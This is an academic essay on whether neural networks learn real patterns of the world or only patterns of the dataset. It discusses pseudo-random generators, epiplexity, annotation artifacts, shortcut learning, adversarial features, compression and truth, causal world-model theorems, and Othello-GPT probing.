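Many common generators make no claim to be secure. The simplest are linear congruential generators, which compute each number from the one before:

xₜ₊₁ = (a·xₜ + c) mod m

With a = 5, c = 3 and m = 16, the sequence starting at 1 continues with 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2. The sequence looks irregular, but odd and even numbers alternate, and the remainders after division by 4 repeat the cycle 1, 0, 3, 2. Each number differs by 8 from the one eight places earlier. When m is a power of two and the sequence runs through all m numbers, the last binary digit repeats every two steps, the last two digits every four, and so on.

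Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained transformers on such sequences and tested them on unseen values of a and c. With m fixed, the transformers succeeded for values of m up to 2³². For m = 2,048, a single layer was enough. Its accuracy jumped at the 2nd, 4th, 8th and each later power-of-two position in the sequence, because looking further back let it copy more of the final binary digits. The network received each number as a separate token, so it had to learn the binary digits from the sequences. Networks needed at least three layers to handle unseen values of m as well. They first estimated m from the sequence, which worked for m up to about 2¹⁶.

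Permuted congruential generators are harder to predict because they run the same formula on a hidden number but output only a scrambled and shortened version of it. In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (Tao and Barkeshli, 2025), networks trained on one such generator with a 16-bit hidden number predicted new sequences almost perfectly after seeing 128 outputs. Even when a simpler generator output just one bit of its hidden number at a time, a network reached 95% accuracy by the 256th bit.

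The difficulty rose steadily with the size of the hidden number. To reach 90% accuracy, a network needed about ½√m outputs, which is 128 for m = 2¹⁶ and 1,024 for m = 2²², the largest size tested. From 2²⁰ upwards, training made almost no progress within the available budget unless it began with smaller generators. The default generator in NumPy, a widely used maths library, belongs to the same family but has a 128-bit hidden number. If the formula held that far, a network would need about nine billion billion outputs. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the sizes tested, but it suggests that a generator can be unlearnable in practice without being cryptographically secure.

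These generators are learnable because a network can discover their structure in stages. A network that has found the cycle in the last digit already predicts slightly better, and it can build on that to find the next. Noisy parity has no such first step, and a secure generator by definition cannot have one. The linear generators tested were also fairly weak. Such generators need 88 bits to pass BigCrush, a demanding set of statistical tests, and the largest that Tao and colleagues tried had 32.

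### What a limited learner has to learn

A learner with limited computation can also need to learn more structure. In the Game of Life, an observer without enough computation to run every cell update can predict better by learning about objects such as Dennett's glider and what happens when they collide. This takes a longer program than Conway's rule alone. Finzi and colleagues define emergence by comparing two observers with different time limits. A process is emergent if both need programs of about the same length to predict one step, but the observer with less time needs a longer and longer program to predict many steps as the system grows. They argue that Life fits this definition, but they have not proved or tested this.

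Their experiments use a simpler system, a single row of cells in which each cell's next state depends on itself and its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules, so specifying one takes eight bits. They trained transformers to take the starting state of a 64-cell row and predict its state 48 steps later.

| Rule | Next state of a cell | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity | Loss during training |
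|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour | Low | Low | Soon reaches its minimum |
| 30 | Its left neighbour's state, reversed if the cell or its right neighbour is on | High | Low | Doesn't fall |
| 54 | Its own state, reversed if either neighbour is on | Medium | High | Keeps falling slowly |

Under rule 15, 48 steps just shift the whole row 48 places. For these networks, rule 30's output was close to pure noise, while rule 54's mixed noise with learnable structure. All three are equally trivial for an observer with unlimited time.

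Running rule 30 for 48 steps on 64 cells is trivial for a laptop, since it takes only 3,072 updates. The formal definition of epiplexity allows any program that runs within the time limit, including a short one that applies the rule. The networks failed on rule 30 because of limits on what a transformer can compute in one pass or what training can find, not because the calculation is long. The measured epiplexity therefore describes these networks more than it describes efficient observers in general.

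A second experiment with rule 54 compared networks that predicted the row 64 steps ahead directly with networks that first wrote out the row at every fourth step. With little computing power, the direct networks gave the shorter total description, and their epiplexity rose as computing power increased. Beyond a certain point, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better, and both the total description and the epiplexity dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues think that these networks had learned the rule itself, while the direct ones had been learning about moving patterns (gliders) and their collisions. The evidence is indirect, because it comes from code lengths rather than from gliders found in the activations. The researchers expect such sudden simplification to be rare with natural data, where brute-force simulation takes far too much computation.

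A limited learner benefits from learning the statistics of a chaotic system. The Lorenz equations move a point through space along a butterfly-shaped path that never repeats. Small errors in the starting position grow about 2.7-fold in each unit of Lyapunov time, so each unit loses 1.44 bits of precision. A position given to ten binary digits is of little use after about seven units. Finzi and colleagues trained a language model to predict the position after 30 units. Knowing the starting point barely improved its loss, but the positions it generated approximated the butterfly shape well. An observer who could calculate the exact path would not need to know that shape.

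### Inferring what the author already knew

Finzi and colleagues also return to Sutskever's example of a detective novel. The author can choose the murderer first and then invent the clues, but a reader has to infer the murderer from the clues. Predicting a text can therefore require abilities that weren't needed to write it.

To test this, researchers applied rule 30 for four steps to rows of 32 cells and showed a network the result, along with all but the first few cells of the starting row. With h cells hidden, the best possible loss is h bits, and the networks reached it for up to five hidden cells. The computation needed to reach this loss grew exponentially with h, as it would if the network tried all 2ʰ possibilities for the hidden cells. Epiplexity also grew with h.

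In an easier version, a program generated sequences of eight symbols from a table of probabilities, and the network was given only part of the table. The network learned to read the probabilities it was given and to estimate the missing ones from the sequence so far, although the program that produced the data never estimated anything. This supports Sutskever's claim that good prediction can require working out hidden causes. But the case was very favourable, because there were few hidden causes and the sequences contained enough evidence to recover them.

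What a network learns this way can help with other tasks. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on records of chess games that gave either the moves or the final position first. Putting the final position first made the games harder to predict but raised the epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, the networks trained on position-first records solved chess puzzles about as well as the others and were considerably better at judging which side was ahead.

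Natural datasets also differ in how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from them, which is called their epiplexity. With equal dataset size and computing power, web text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess records and then small images. Over 99% of the information in the images was random to the networks, mostly because the networks couldn't predict exact pixel values.

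### Is an unextractable pattern real?

The million bits from the generator contain a real pattern by Dennett's definition, which requires only that a shorter description exists. Anyone who learns the seed can predict every remaining bit, so the pattern also supports predictions about new cases, as Ladyman and Ross require. People who exchange encrypted messages depend on patterns like this. If a pattern were real only when efficient observers could find it, publishing the seed would make this pattern real without changing the file.

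The opposite answer relies on Wallace's definition of a real pattern, which requires the pattern to be useful for prediction. Knowing that a seed exists doesn't help an observer who lacks it predict the file. Finzi and colleagues treat information as relative to the observer, so the same file can be random to one person and highly structured to another. Someone who holds this view can accept that publishing the seed creates a real pattern, because it changes what observers can do with the file.

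The two answers also treat the glider differently. For an observer who has the first Life grid and unlimited time, the glider saves no bits in predicting later grids, because the rule already determines them. If we count only bits, the seed matters and the glider is dispensable. Adding a time limit makes the glider matter and makes the seed useless to anyone who doesn't already have it. The objects and causes that Sutskever expects networks to represent are much more like gliders than seeds, so the time-limited criterion is better for judging what networks learn. Adopting it means accepting, with Gładziejewski, that the patterns available to a learner depend partly on the learner, and giving up Kolmogorov complexity as the standard that larger networks approach. Encrypted files and random keys are probably a small part of ordinary text, but a larger network would get no closer to their shortest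 descriptions.

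## Regularities of the dataset that are not regularities of the world

Encryption hides some patterns from every efficient learner. Other patterns are easy to learn but hold only in the dataset, because of how people collected, wrote or labelled it. The third premise of Sutskever's argument, that the regularities of a large and varied dataset are mostly regularities of the world, requires these patterns to be a minority.

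### Labelling half a pair of sentences

In natural language inference, a program reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies the hypothesis as definitely true given the premise (entailment), possibly true (neutral) or definitely false (contradiction). To build SNLI, a large dataset for this task, researchers showed photo captions to paid online workers, who wrote one hypothesis of each kind for each caption. One caption described a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The hypotheses were that at least three people were on the dock (entailment), that the woman was selling the sticks to support her family (neutral), and that she was not taking any money for them (contradiction).

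The label describes how the two sentences relate, so the hypothesis alone shouldn't reveal it. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier without the premises, using only the words and pairs of neighbouring words in each hypothesis. The table gives its accuracy in percent on SNLI and on MultiNLI, a later dataset with more kinds of text.

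| Test set | Always guessing the commonest label | Classifier that saw only the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 67.0 |
| MultiNLI, same genres as in training | 35.4 | 53.9 |
| MultiNLI, new genres | 35.2 | 52.3 |

The clues, which Gururangan and colleagues call annotation artifacts, came from the workers' habits. Workers could quickly contradict a caption by adding "no" or "nobody", or by saying that the people in it were sleeping. Adding a reason or a purpose was a quick way to write a neutral hypothesis, so neutral hypotheses tended to be long. For entailment, workers often deleted words or chose vaguer ones, and 8.8% of entailed hypotheses used only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. Some habits probably came from the instructions, whose example turned two dogs running through a field into "animals outdoors". Both words were among the five most closely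 tied to entailment.

The workers' habits can be used to compress the labels. With three equally common labels, each takes 1.58 bits to encode. If a classifier that uses the habits is right 67% of the time and its errors are evenly split between the other two labels, each label takes 1.24 bits, which saves about 34,000 bits over 100,000 labels. The habits are therefore a real pattern by Dennett's criterion, provided the classifier can be described in fewer bits than it saves. They also predict new cases, as Ladyman and Ross require, as long as similar workers write them under the same instructions. But nobody adds "not" to a sentence in a contract or a newspaper in order to produce a contradiction, so there is no reason to expect the pattern to hold there.

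Networks given both sentences also seem to have used these clues. Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test set into easy pairs, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard pairs, which it got wrong. The best of three leading networks scored 93.4% on the easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. The second score is still far above chance, so the network had probably learned something about inference too. The division is imperfect, because some easy pairs require real knowledge, such as the fact that a dog is an animal. The hard pairs can also contain new clues. Removing every contradiction that contains "no", for example, makes the word a sign of the other two labels.

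The problem was common. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) reports that on six of ten inference datasets, classifiers that saw only the hypothesis did better than always guessing the most common label. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) describes three transformers that scored about 35% on MultiNLI when researchers removed the premises at test time, while an older network scored 45%. These low scores don't show that transformers avoid the problem, because a missing premise is unlike anything in the training data. A transformer could fail on such incomplete pairs and still rely on the word "not" whenever a premise is present.

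### Diagnosing the hospital

Medical images contain clues about where they were made. In 2018, John Zech and his co-workers found that networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays could also identify, almost perfectly, the hospital system each image came from. About 34% of the images from one system showed pneumonia, against about 1% from another, so the hospital system was a strong predictor of the diagnosis.

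Suppose a dataset takes half its images from each of these two hospital systems. Recording whether an image shows pneumonia takes an average of 0.67 bits if the hospital is unknown and 0.50 bits if it is known, a saving of nearly 1,700 bits over 10,000 images. Now suppose a third hospital has the same scanners as the first, but only 1% of its patients have pneumonia. Using the scanner to predict pneumonia would lengthen the description of this hospital's data. A model that gives every image from such a scanner a 34% chance of pneumonia needs 0.61 bits per image there, while a model that always predicts the original dataset's average rate needs only 0.30.

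A rule of this kind is a shortcut. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a popular fake news dataset, follows Geirhos and colleagues in defining a shortcut as a rule that succeeds on benchmark data but fails when the distribution shifts. The high rate of pneumonia at the first hospital is a fact about the world, and a doctor there should take it into account, but it is an error to treat the look of a scanner's images as a sign of disease everywhere.

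### Sentence patterns and truthful style

Language models can learn shortcuts from grammar. If most questions of a certain form concern geography, a model could answer from the form and the name "Paris" alone. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested this on OLMo-2, a family of openly available models. They trained the models further on facts from Wikipedia, using a different sentence pattern for each kind of fact, such as a place's country or a book's genre. Every pattern meant only that two things were related, so using the genre pattern for a country shouldn't have changed the answer. The table shows the percentage of answers the model with 13 billion weights got right.

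| Wording of the prompt | Usual pattern for this kind of fact | Pattern from another kind of fact |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94 | 40 |
| Key words replaced by synonyms | 93 | 42 |
| Key words replaced by antonyms | 93 | 56 |
| Paraphrase with different grammar | 84 | 50 |
| Random words, same grammar | 13 | 24 |

Replacing key words with their opposites while keeping the usual pattern barely changed the accuracy. Using another fact's pattern cut the accuracy by more than half, even though the meaning stayed the same. Shaib and colleagues also found a model that answered "France" to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", but the last row suggests that such answers are the exception.

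The researchers built this correlation into the training data, so the experiment shows that large models can pick up such a shortcut, but it doesn't show how many they have. Tests of models without this extra training gave mixed results. The accuracy of OLMo-2 with 7 billion weights at classifying the sentiment of short messages fell from 85% to 48% when the prompts used patterns from other tasks. Llama-4-Maverick's accuracy on an inference task fell only from 84% to 81%.

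Tests of models' truthfulness have the same weakness. TruthfulQA has 790 questions about common misconceptions, each with one true and one false answer. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) described each answer by six features of its style, including length, hedging and number of negations. A simple classifier given only these features, without the question, labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly, where guessing would score 50%. Without the negation count, it scored 62.5%.

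Negation helps identify true answers because the true answer to a question about a misconception is often a denial. This regularity comes from the choice of questions, and it would mislead a model that applied it to questions about capital cities. In another benchmark, HaluEval QA, false answers average 11.2 words and true ones 2.3, so length is almost enough to tell them apart.

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that a model trained to choose an answer without seeing the picture or the question reached 51% accuracy on a benchmark of questions about pictures, each with ten options. The options therefore contain clues to the right answer, but the paper adds that a model that sees the question won't necessarily use them.

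### Patterns that people can't see

People can notice all of these clues once they are pointed out, but image networks also use patterns that people can't see. An adversarial example is a picture whose pixels have been altered so slightly that it looks the same, yet a network gives it a different label. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that these errors, which many researchers had regarded as aberrations, often come from patterns that do predict the label.

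They define a feature f as any formula that turns a picture x into a number, scaled to average zero. With two classes, written y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

average of y·f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is robustly useful if it still predicts the label after the most harmful small change δ to each picture:

average of the minimum over δ of y·f(x + δ) ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Ordinary training lowers the loss without distinguishing robust features from non-robust ones, so a network will use an imperceptible texture as readily as a tail or a pair of ears.

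To test whether non-robust features are really useful, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which almost nothing else was:

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. They altered each training picture slightly until the network gave it a chosen wrong label, so that it called a dog, for example, a cat.
3. They stored the altered picture, which still looked like a dog, with the label "cat".
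4. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary pictures with the correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looked mislabeled. Yet the new network classified 63.3% of the ordinary test pictures correctly when the researchers had chosen the wrong labels at random, and 43.7% when they had given every picture in a class the same wrong label. Guessing would score 10%, and a network trained on the original data scored 95.3%. The 43.7% result is more informative because, if every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", anything a network learns from visible ears and tails will make it call real dogs cats.

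Critics objected that the wrong labels came from a network that had seen correct ones, so knowledge could have leaked from the old network to the new one. Ilyas and colleagues agreed but replied that only non-robust features could have carried that knowledge. Gabriel Goh showed that visible features may explain a small part of the 63.3%. They can't explain the 43.7%, because in that experiment they would lead the network to wrong answers. But not every adversarial example reveals a useful pattern. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes those that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in one network's weights.

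Other networks use these features too. Pictures altered to fool a ResNet-50 often fooled other architectures, especially those that learned best from the mislabelled pictures. This is good evidence that the patterns are in the data, but weaker evidence that they are in cats and dogs, because the training and test pictures came from the same collection. A faint trace of how people chose, shrank or stored the pictures would produce the same result if it differed between classes.

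### Artifacts that carry information

Cameron Buckner suggests that some non-robust features may be artifacts rather than real patterns or noise. He uses the word for systematic, repeatable patterns that arise from the interaction between the world and the instrument that records or processes it. The Doppler effect is a familiar example. The horn of a passing train seems to drop in pitch, and a naive listener may conclude that the horn itself has changed. Someone who knows the cause can use the effect to measure speed, as weather radar does.

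Another of Buckner's examples comes from signal processing. If one approximates a sudden jump with a sum of smooth waves, the sum overshoots beside the jump. Adding more waves narrows the overshoot but never removes it. The overshoot shows where the jump is but gives the wrong height. In a heart recording, it could help someone time the beats, but it could seriously mislead someone who used its height to calibrate a pacemaker. Whether an artifact counts as an error depends on what it is used for, and using one safely requires knowing what produced it.

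Annotation artifacts fit this account. Once Namjoo and colleagues knew which stylistic features revealed the answers in TruthfulQA, they used those features to find and remove the worst question pairs. On the remaining 476 pairs, the classifier did barely better than chance.

Buckner also allows that some non-robust features may be patterns in the world that people can't perceive. Many birds have four kinds of colour receptor, so they see contrasts in plumage that most people miss. To tell such patterns from artifacts, Buckner suggests applying many learning methods to the same data and trusting the features that keep appearing. This can expose artifacts of one architecture but not artifacts of the data. Gururangan and colleagues tried two other kinds of hypothesis-only classifier and got similar scores, because all three learned the same workers' habits.

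### Does compressing text favour the truth?

Writers also make mistakes, which a text predictor has to encode. Compression may still favour the truth, because one correct rule covers any number of problems, while careless errors differ from case to case and must be stored one by one. This argument doesn't apply to systematic errors, which follow a rule of their own and so can also be compressed.

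Krestnikov tested both cases in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026). The main training sets contained 5,000 problems in arithmetic, algebra and calculus, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one version, while in the other all wrong solutions to a given type of problem contained the same mistake, such as expanding a(b + c) to ab + c. Krestnikov trained transformers with 3.5 to 86 million weights from scratch on these texts.

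The usual way to score such a model is to check whether it gives the correct answer a higher probability than one wrong answer. This is misleading if there are many possible errors. A model that had only learned that half of all solutions are wrong might give the correct answer 50% and each of ten wrong answers 5%. It would win every comparison without favouring the truth. Krestnikov therefore added up the probability of every error that the generating program could have made:

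share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over all possible errors)

A model that merely reproduces the frequencies in the data scores exactly 50%.

| Weights | Share against random errors | Comparisons won against one random error | Share against one consistent false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
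| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

The largest model favoured the correct answer over random errors, but far less than the ordinary comparison suggested. On a second set of problems, the correct answer's share was 59.4% at the same model size. Small models scatter probability over answers they have never seen, so their low shares don't show that they favoured errors. On a related set with no errors, the smallest model gave only 64% to the correct answer, while the largest gave it 99.7%.

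No model tended to assign higher probability to true solutions than to solutions that followed the consistent false rule. The shares fell slightly below 50% because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter texts tend to get higher probabilities. Among solutions of equal length, the shares were between 46.7% and 49.3%.

Perfect compression of these texts wouldn't favour the truth in either case. Half the solutions are wrong, so a model with the lowest possible loss would assign the correct answer a probability of exactly 50%. The largest model assigned it nine percentage points more, which made its code at least 0.02 bits longer per solution than necessary.

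Krestnikov tried twice to show that compression caused this preference and failed both times. One experiment used up to ten false rules for each type of problem and picked one at random each time. Encoding which rule applied takes extra bits, so the correct answer's share should have risen with the number of rules. Instead, it was 47.9% with one rule, 47.8% with two and 38.7% with ten. Over the same range, the correct answer's win rate in ordinary comparisons rose from 47% to 90%.

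The other experiment made a single false rule longer. The rule added an offset to the product of two numbers a and b, using a to pick the offset from a table with L entries. A longer table takes more bits to store, so the correct answer's share should have risen as L grew. In the largest model, that share was 55.6% with one entry, 51.9% with four, 52.6% with 16 and 51.3% with 64. The one-entry version is also the only consistent false rule that lost to the correct one. Krestnikov notes that it changed only the first multiplication and left the rest of the solution correct, but has no tested explanation.

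Whether a model could predict the error did make a difference. In a further test, with models of 418 million to 3.08 billion weights, the correct answer's share was 54% to 57% when the errors were random. When a digit in the problem determined which of ten offsets to add, the share fell to between 43% and 45%. The models still gave the correct answer more probability than the wrong answer the rule produced. The lower share may also partly reflect weaker arithmetic.

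Frequency also mattered. A model gave the false answer the higher probability in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed a consistent false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. Random errors were less harmful. With four randomly wrong solutions for every correct one, the correct answer still had a share of 36%, compared with the 20% expected from frequency alone.

These results suggest that training on text removes scattered errors better than shared misconceptions. They may understate the advantage of truth in ordinary text, where a false rule has consequences. Someone who expands brackets wrongly will eventually get a bill or a measurement that doesn't add up, and other documents will record the discrepancy. Krestnikov's problems had few such connections. Adding a verification step to the problems did help the correct answers against a consistent false rule, but Krestnikov reports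 only the ordinary comparison for this variant. Another test replaced names consistently in Wikipedia paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". The models didn't favour the originals, but when names are replaced consistently, little within a paragraph contradicts the false version.

### What an adaptable agent must have learned

Krestnikov's models only had to reproduce a fixed collection of text. A learner that must keep making good decisions when conditions change can't treat all regularities alike. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that it must have learned an approximate model of what causes what. This result is the best reply to the evidence from shortcuts, because it gives a reason why performing well across many conditions should require learning patterns of the world.

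"Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models" describes the world as a network of variables, with arrows from causes to effects and a probability for each variable given its causes. An agent observes some of the variables and makes a decision. Its regret is how much worse the result is, on average, than that of the best possible decision. An intervention changes one variable from outside, as when someone pushes a barometer's needle down. The paper proves that if the agent's regret never exceeds δ under any such local change or any random mixture of them, its decisions alone are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects the outcome. The errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to δ when δ is small, and an agent with no regret yields the exact model.

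The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a harbour master loses 30 by closing the harbour for a day and 100 by leaving it open in a storm. Closing is better when the chance of a storm exceeds 30%. Storms normally come on 20% of days. Suppose also that someone can cause a storm with probability q, and tells the harbour master the value of q. The total chance of a storm is q + (1 − q) × 0.2, which reaches 30% when q is one eighth. An observer who knows the losses and sees the decision switch at one eighth can calculate that the normal chance of a storm is 20%.

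Intervening on a barometer reveals the direction of cause. A harbour master who ignores a needle that somebody has pushed down must know that needles don't cause storms. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* extends this intuition, arguing that to control an outcome despite disturbances, an agent has to know what influences the outcome, what influences those influences, and so on.

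The theorem assumes that the agent's decisions don't affect the variables that determine the outcome. This suits a diagnosis but not a treatment. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, remove this restriction. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, change what the agent must be good at. Their agent stays in one environment but must achieve many different goals, each a sequence of up to n steps. If it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, an observer can estimate the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

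√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The method is to offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and record which one it pursues. For example, a robot might have to choose between opening a door at most 30 times in 100 tries and opening it more often. A competent robot will choose the likelier goal, so a series of such choices narrows down how often the door opens. For an event with a probability of one half and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.11 for goals of 51 steps and 0.03 for goals of 501.

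Richens and colleagues tested this on simulated agents in a world with 20 states and five actions. They recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even though the agents failed completely at some goals. They also proved that the method can't work for an agent whose goals concern only the immediate result of its next action, because it can act perfectly without revealing anything about the probabilities.

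### Whether broad training data are enough

Both theorems assume an agent that already performs well under many conditions or on many goals. They show what such an agent must have learned, but not that training on a large dataset produces one. Richens and Everitt point out that if the training data don't determine the causal model, an agent can't learn the model from the data and so can't adapt.

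Observations made under fixed conditions generally don't determine the causal model, as the two models of the barometer showed, but observations from changed conditions can. A stormy year makes needles fall more often, but a batch of faulty barometers doesn't bring more storms. Internet text describes many such changes, but no collection covers every change to every relevant variable, as the theorem requires. Richens and Everitt expect agents that can handle fewer changes to have learned part of the causal model.

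The theorem also requires the agent to cope with changes it knows about. An agent that copes without being told of the changes satisfies this condition too, but that is harder. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies agents that have to infer the change from their own experience, and so must store what they know about the world in memory. The 2025 theorem about goals assumed that the agent observes the whole state of its environment, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that observe only part of it. That is closer to the position of a language model, which observes documents but never the events they describe. But a model trained only to predict documents isn't pursuing multi-step goals, so these results apply more directly to language models that are later trained as agents.

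More varied data don't necessarily remove shortcuts either. Suppose the X-rays come from 100 hospitals instead of two. Learning what pneumonia looks like now helps at every hospital, while recognizing any one scanner helps with only a small share of the images. But a large network can shorten its code further by also storing each hospital's rate of pneumonia. As with a copyright notice repeated on a million web pages, storing each rate saves more bits than it takes up once the dataset is large enough. Variety therefore gives a good compressor reason to learn the world's patterns, but it will still keep the dataset's patterns too.

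The theorem also doesn't cover some of the patterns in this section. Richens and Everitt note that selection biases, which affect what gets into the data, are hard to describe as interventions. The link between negation and truth in TruthfulQA is a bias of this kind because it depends on which questions people chose to include.

For a network that predicts text, the process that produced the data also includes the writers. A causal model of SNLI would include the worker who had to invent a contradiction and used the word "not". A network that could adapt to new writers as well as new subjects would still represent the workers' habits, but it would attribute them to the workers and could ignore them when somebody else had written the text.

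## What networks learn in small worlds with known rules

In a board game or a simulated solar system, researchers know the rules that produced the data and can compare them with what a network has learned. They can't check how many of the regularities behind internet text a language model has found, because nobody can list them.

### A board that nobody described

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves, with each game written as a list of squares. The network, called Othello-GPT, was not given the board, the disc colours or the rules. On new games, its top choice for the next move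 was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

Memorising games can't explain this, because Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opened on the square C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

A model that tracks the board encodes such games in fewer bits. Suppose 40 squares are empty and eight of them are legal moves. Encoding the next move takes 5.3 bits if the model can rule out only the occupied squares, and three bits if it can also rule out the illegal moves.

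Li and colleagues tested whether the network represents the board internally by training a probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty. Nonlinear probes were wrong 1.7% of the time at the best layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time at every layer.

They then tested whether the network uses this information. In 1,000 positions, they altered the activations until the probe's reading of one square changed, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.12 errors per position on average, against 2.68 if the edit had not changed the predictions. In another 1,000 positions, the altered board was one that no legal game can reach, so a stored list of games would not help predict the legal moves. The average there was 0.06 errors.

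*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the linear probes had failed because they were trained to predict the wrong property, a disc's colour. Othello-GPT records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. Colour depends on both that and whose turn it is, so the probes failed for the same reason as the linear family in the example with two coin tosses.

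| Method of reading each square | Best accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Guessing the commonest colour for that square and move | 61.8 |
| Linear probe for black, white or empty | 75.0 |
| Nonlinear probe for black, white or empty | 98.7 |
| Linear probe for mine, yours or empty | 99.6 |

Nanda and colleagues also edited the network's representation of the board just by adding a vector to the activations. Changing a disc's owner this way left 0.10 errors per position, and erasing a disc left 0.02. "Mine" and "yours" are sensible variables for this task because the rule for trapping discs is the same for both colours. The networks that Freeborn criticises for using unnatural variables may sometimes just be using different variables from the ones researchers started with.

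### A global board from local rules

Othello-GPT uses more than its internal representation of the board to predict legal moves. From about the thirtieth move, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Most empty squares are legal late in the game, so simpler rules may be enough. Editing the internal board still changed the predictions in these positions, which suggests that the network uses both methods.

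The network also seems to work out the board from many small rules. One neuron responds when a player has just moved to A4 and the squares B4 and C4 are occupied, and marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule applies only to that part of the board, and later layers correct it when it is wrong. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes later work that found neurons for the trapping rule concentrated in the fifth and sixth of the network's eight layers.

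A person would update the board after each move. Nanda and colleagues point out that Othello-GPT can't do this because it would need about as many layers as a game has moves, which is up to 60. A collection of local rules may therefore be close to the best this design allows. The result fits Freeborn's view well, since the network uses these separate rules to track a real global pattern.

Later studies confirm the main finding but show that the usual score understates the models' errors. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on the same games. Those trained from scratch on the full random set made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time, but the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 5.5% when they had to produce two moves in a row. Li and colleagues had looked only at Othello-GPT's top choice, so Cao and colleagues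 added up all the probability it gives to illegal moves. The total stayed low for most of the game but reached 7.1% by move 58.

The training games matter too. Li and colleagues trained a second network on about 140,000 games by human players, most of them from championships. It chose illegal moves 5.17% of the time, and the best nonlinear probes of its activations misclassified 9.4% of board squares. The rules were the same as for the first network, but it had far fewer games to train on, and strong players avoid most of the legal moves.

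### Tracking a hidden state

Unlike an Othello board, the state behind the data is often hidden, so even the best possible predictor can only track the probability of each possible state. Theorists call this list of probabilities a belief state.

A machine has three hidden states, A, B and C. At each step, it prints the letter that matches its state with probability 0.7 and each of the other two letters with probability 0.15. Then it stays in its state with probability 0.6 or moves to either of the others with probability 0.2 each. An observer who knows these rules but sees only the letters updates her probabilities for the hidden state in two steps. First, she multiplies each state's probability by the chance that it would have printed the letter she saw, and rescales the results to add up to one. Then she adjusts for the chance that the machine has changed state.

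| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any letter | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| After seeing "a" | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| After the machine's move | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| After seeing "b" | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.13 |
| After the machine's move | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

If the letters had come in the other order, the final probabilities for A and B would be swapped, so counting letters is not enough to make the best predictions.

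Three probabilities that add up to one can be drawn as a point in a triangle with the states at its corners. In this example, whenever the last letter was "a", the probability of A lies between 0.41 and 0.55, and otherwise it is below 0.34. So the last letter determines which of three separate patches contains the point, and the letter before it determines which of three smaller patches inside that one. This nesting continues without end, so the set of all possible belief states is a fractal, even though the machine has only three states.

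In 2024 Adam Shai and colleagues looked for such a fractal in transformers trained only on the symbols printed by a three-state machine called Mess3. A linear map from the activations to the triangle recovered the belief states, and the fractal appeared. Cao and colleagues later reported that a transformer's attention layers produce this picture by adding up a small correction from every earlier symbol, since a transformer can't update its belief one symbol at a time.

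The result is impressive as a prediction about geometry, but it is less surprising in a machine like the one above. The chance that the next letter is "a" is 0.15 plus 0.55 times the probability of A, so any network that predicts the letters well must have the same fractal in its output. A harder test is a machine in which two belief states give the same odds for the next letter but different odds for later ones, because a network that kept only the information needed to predict the next letter would merge the two states.

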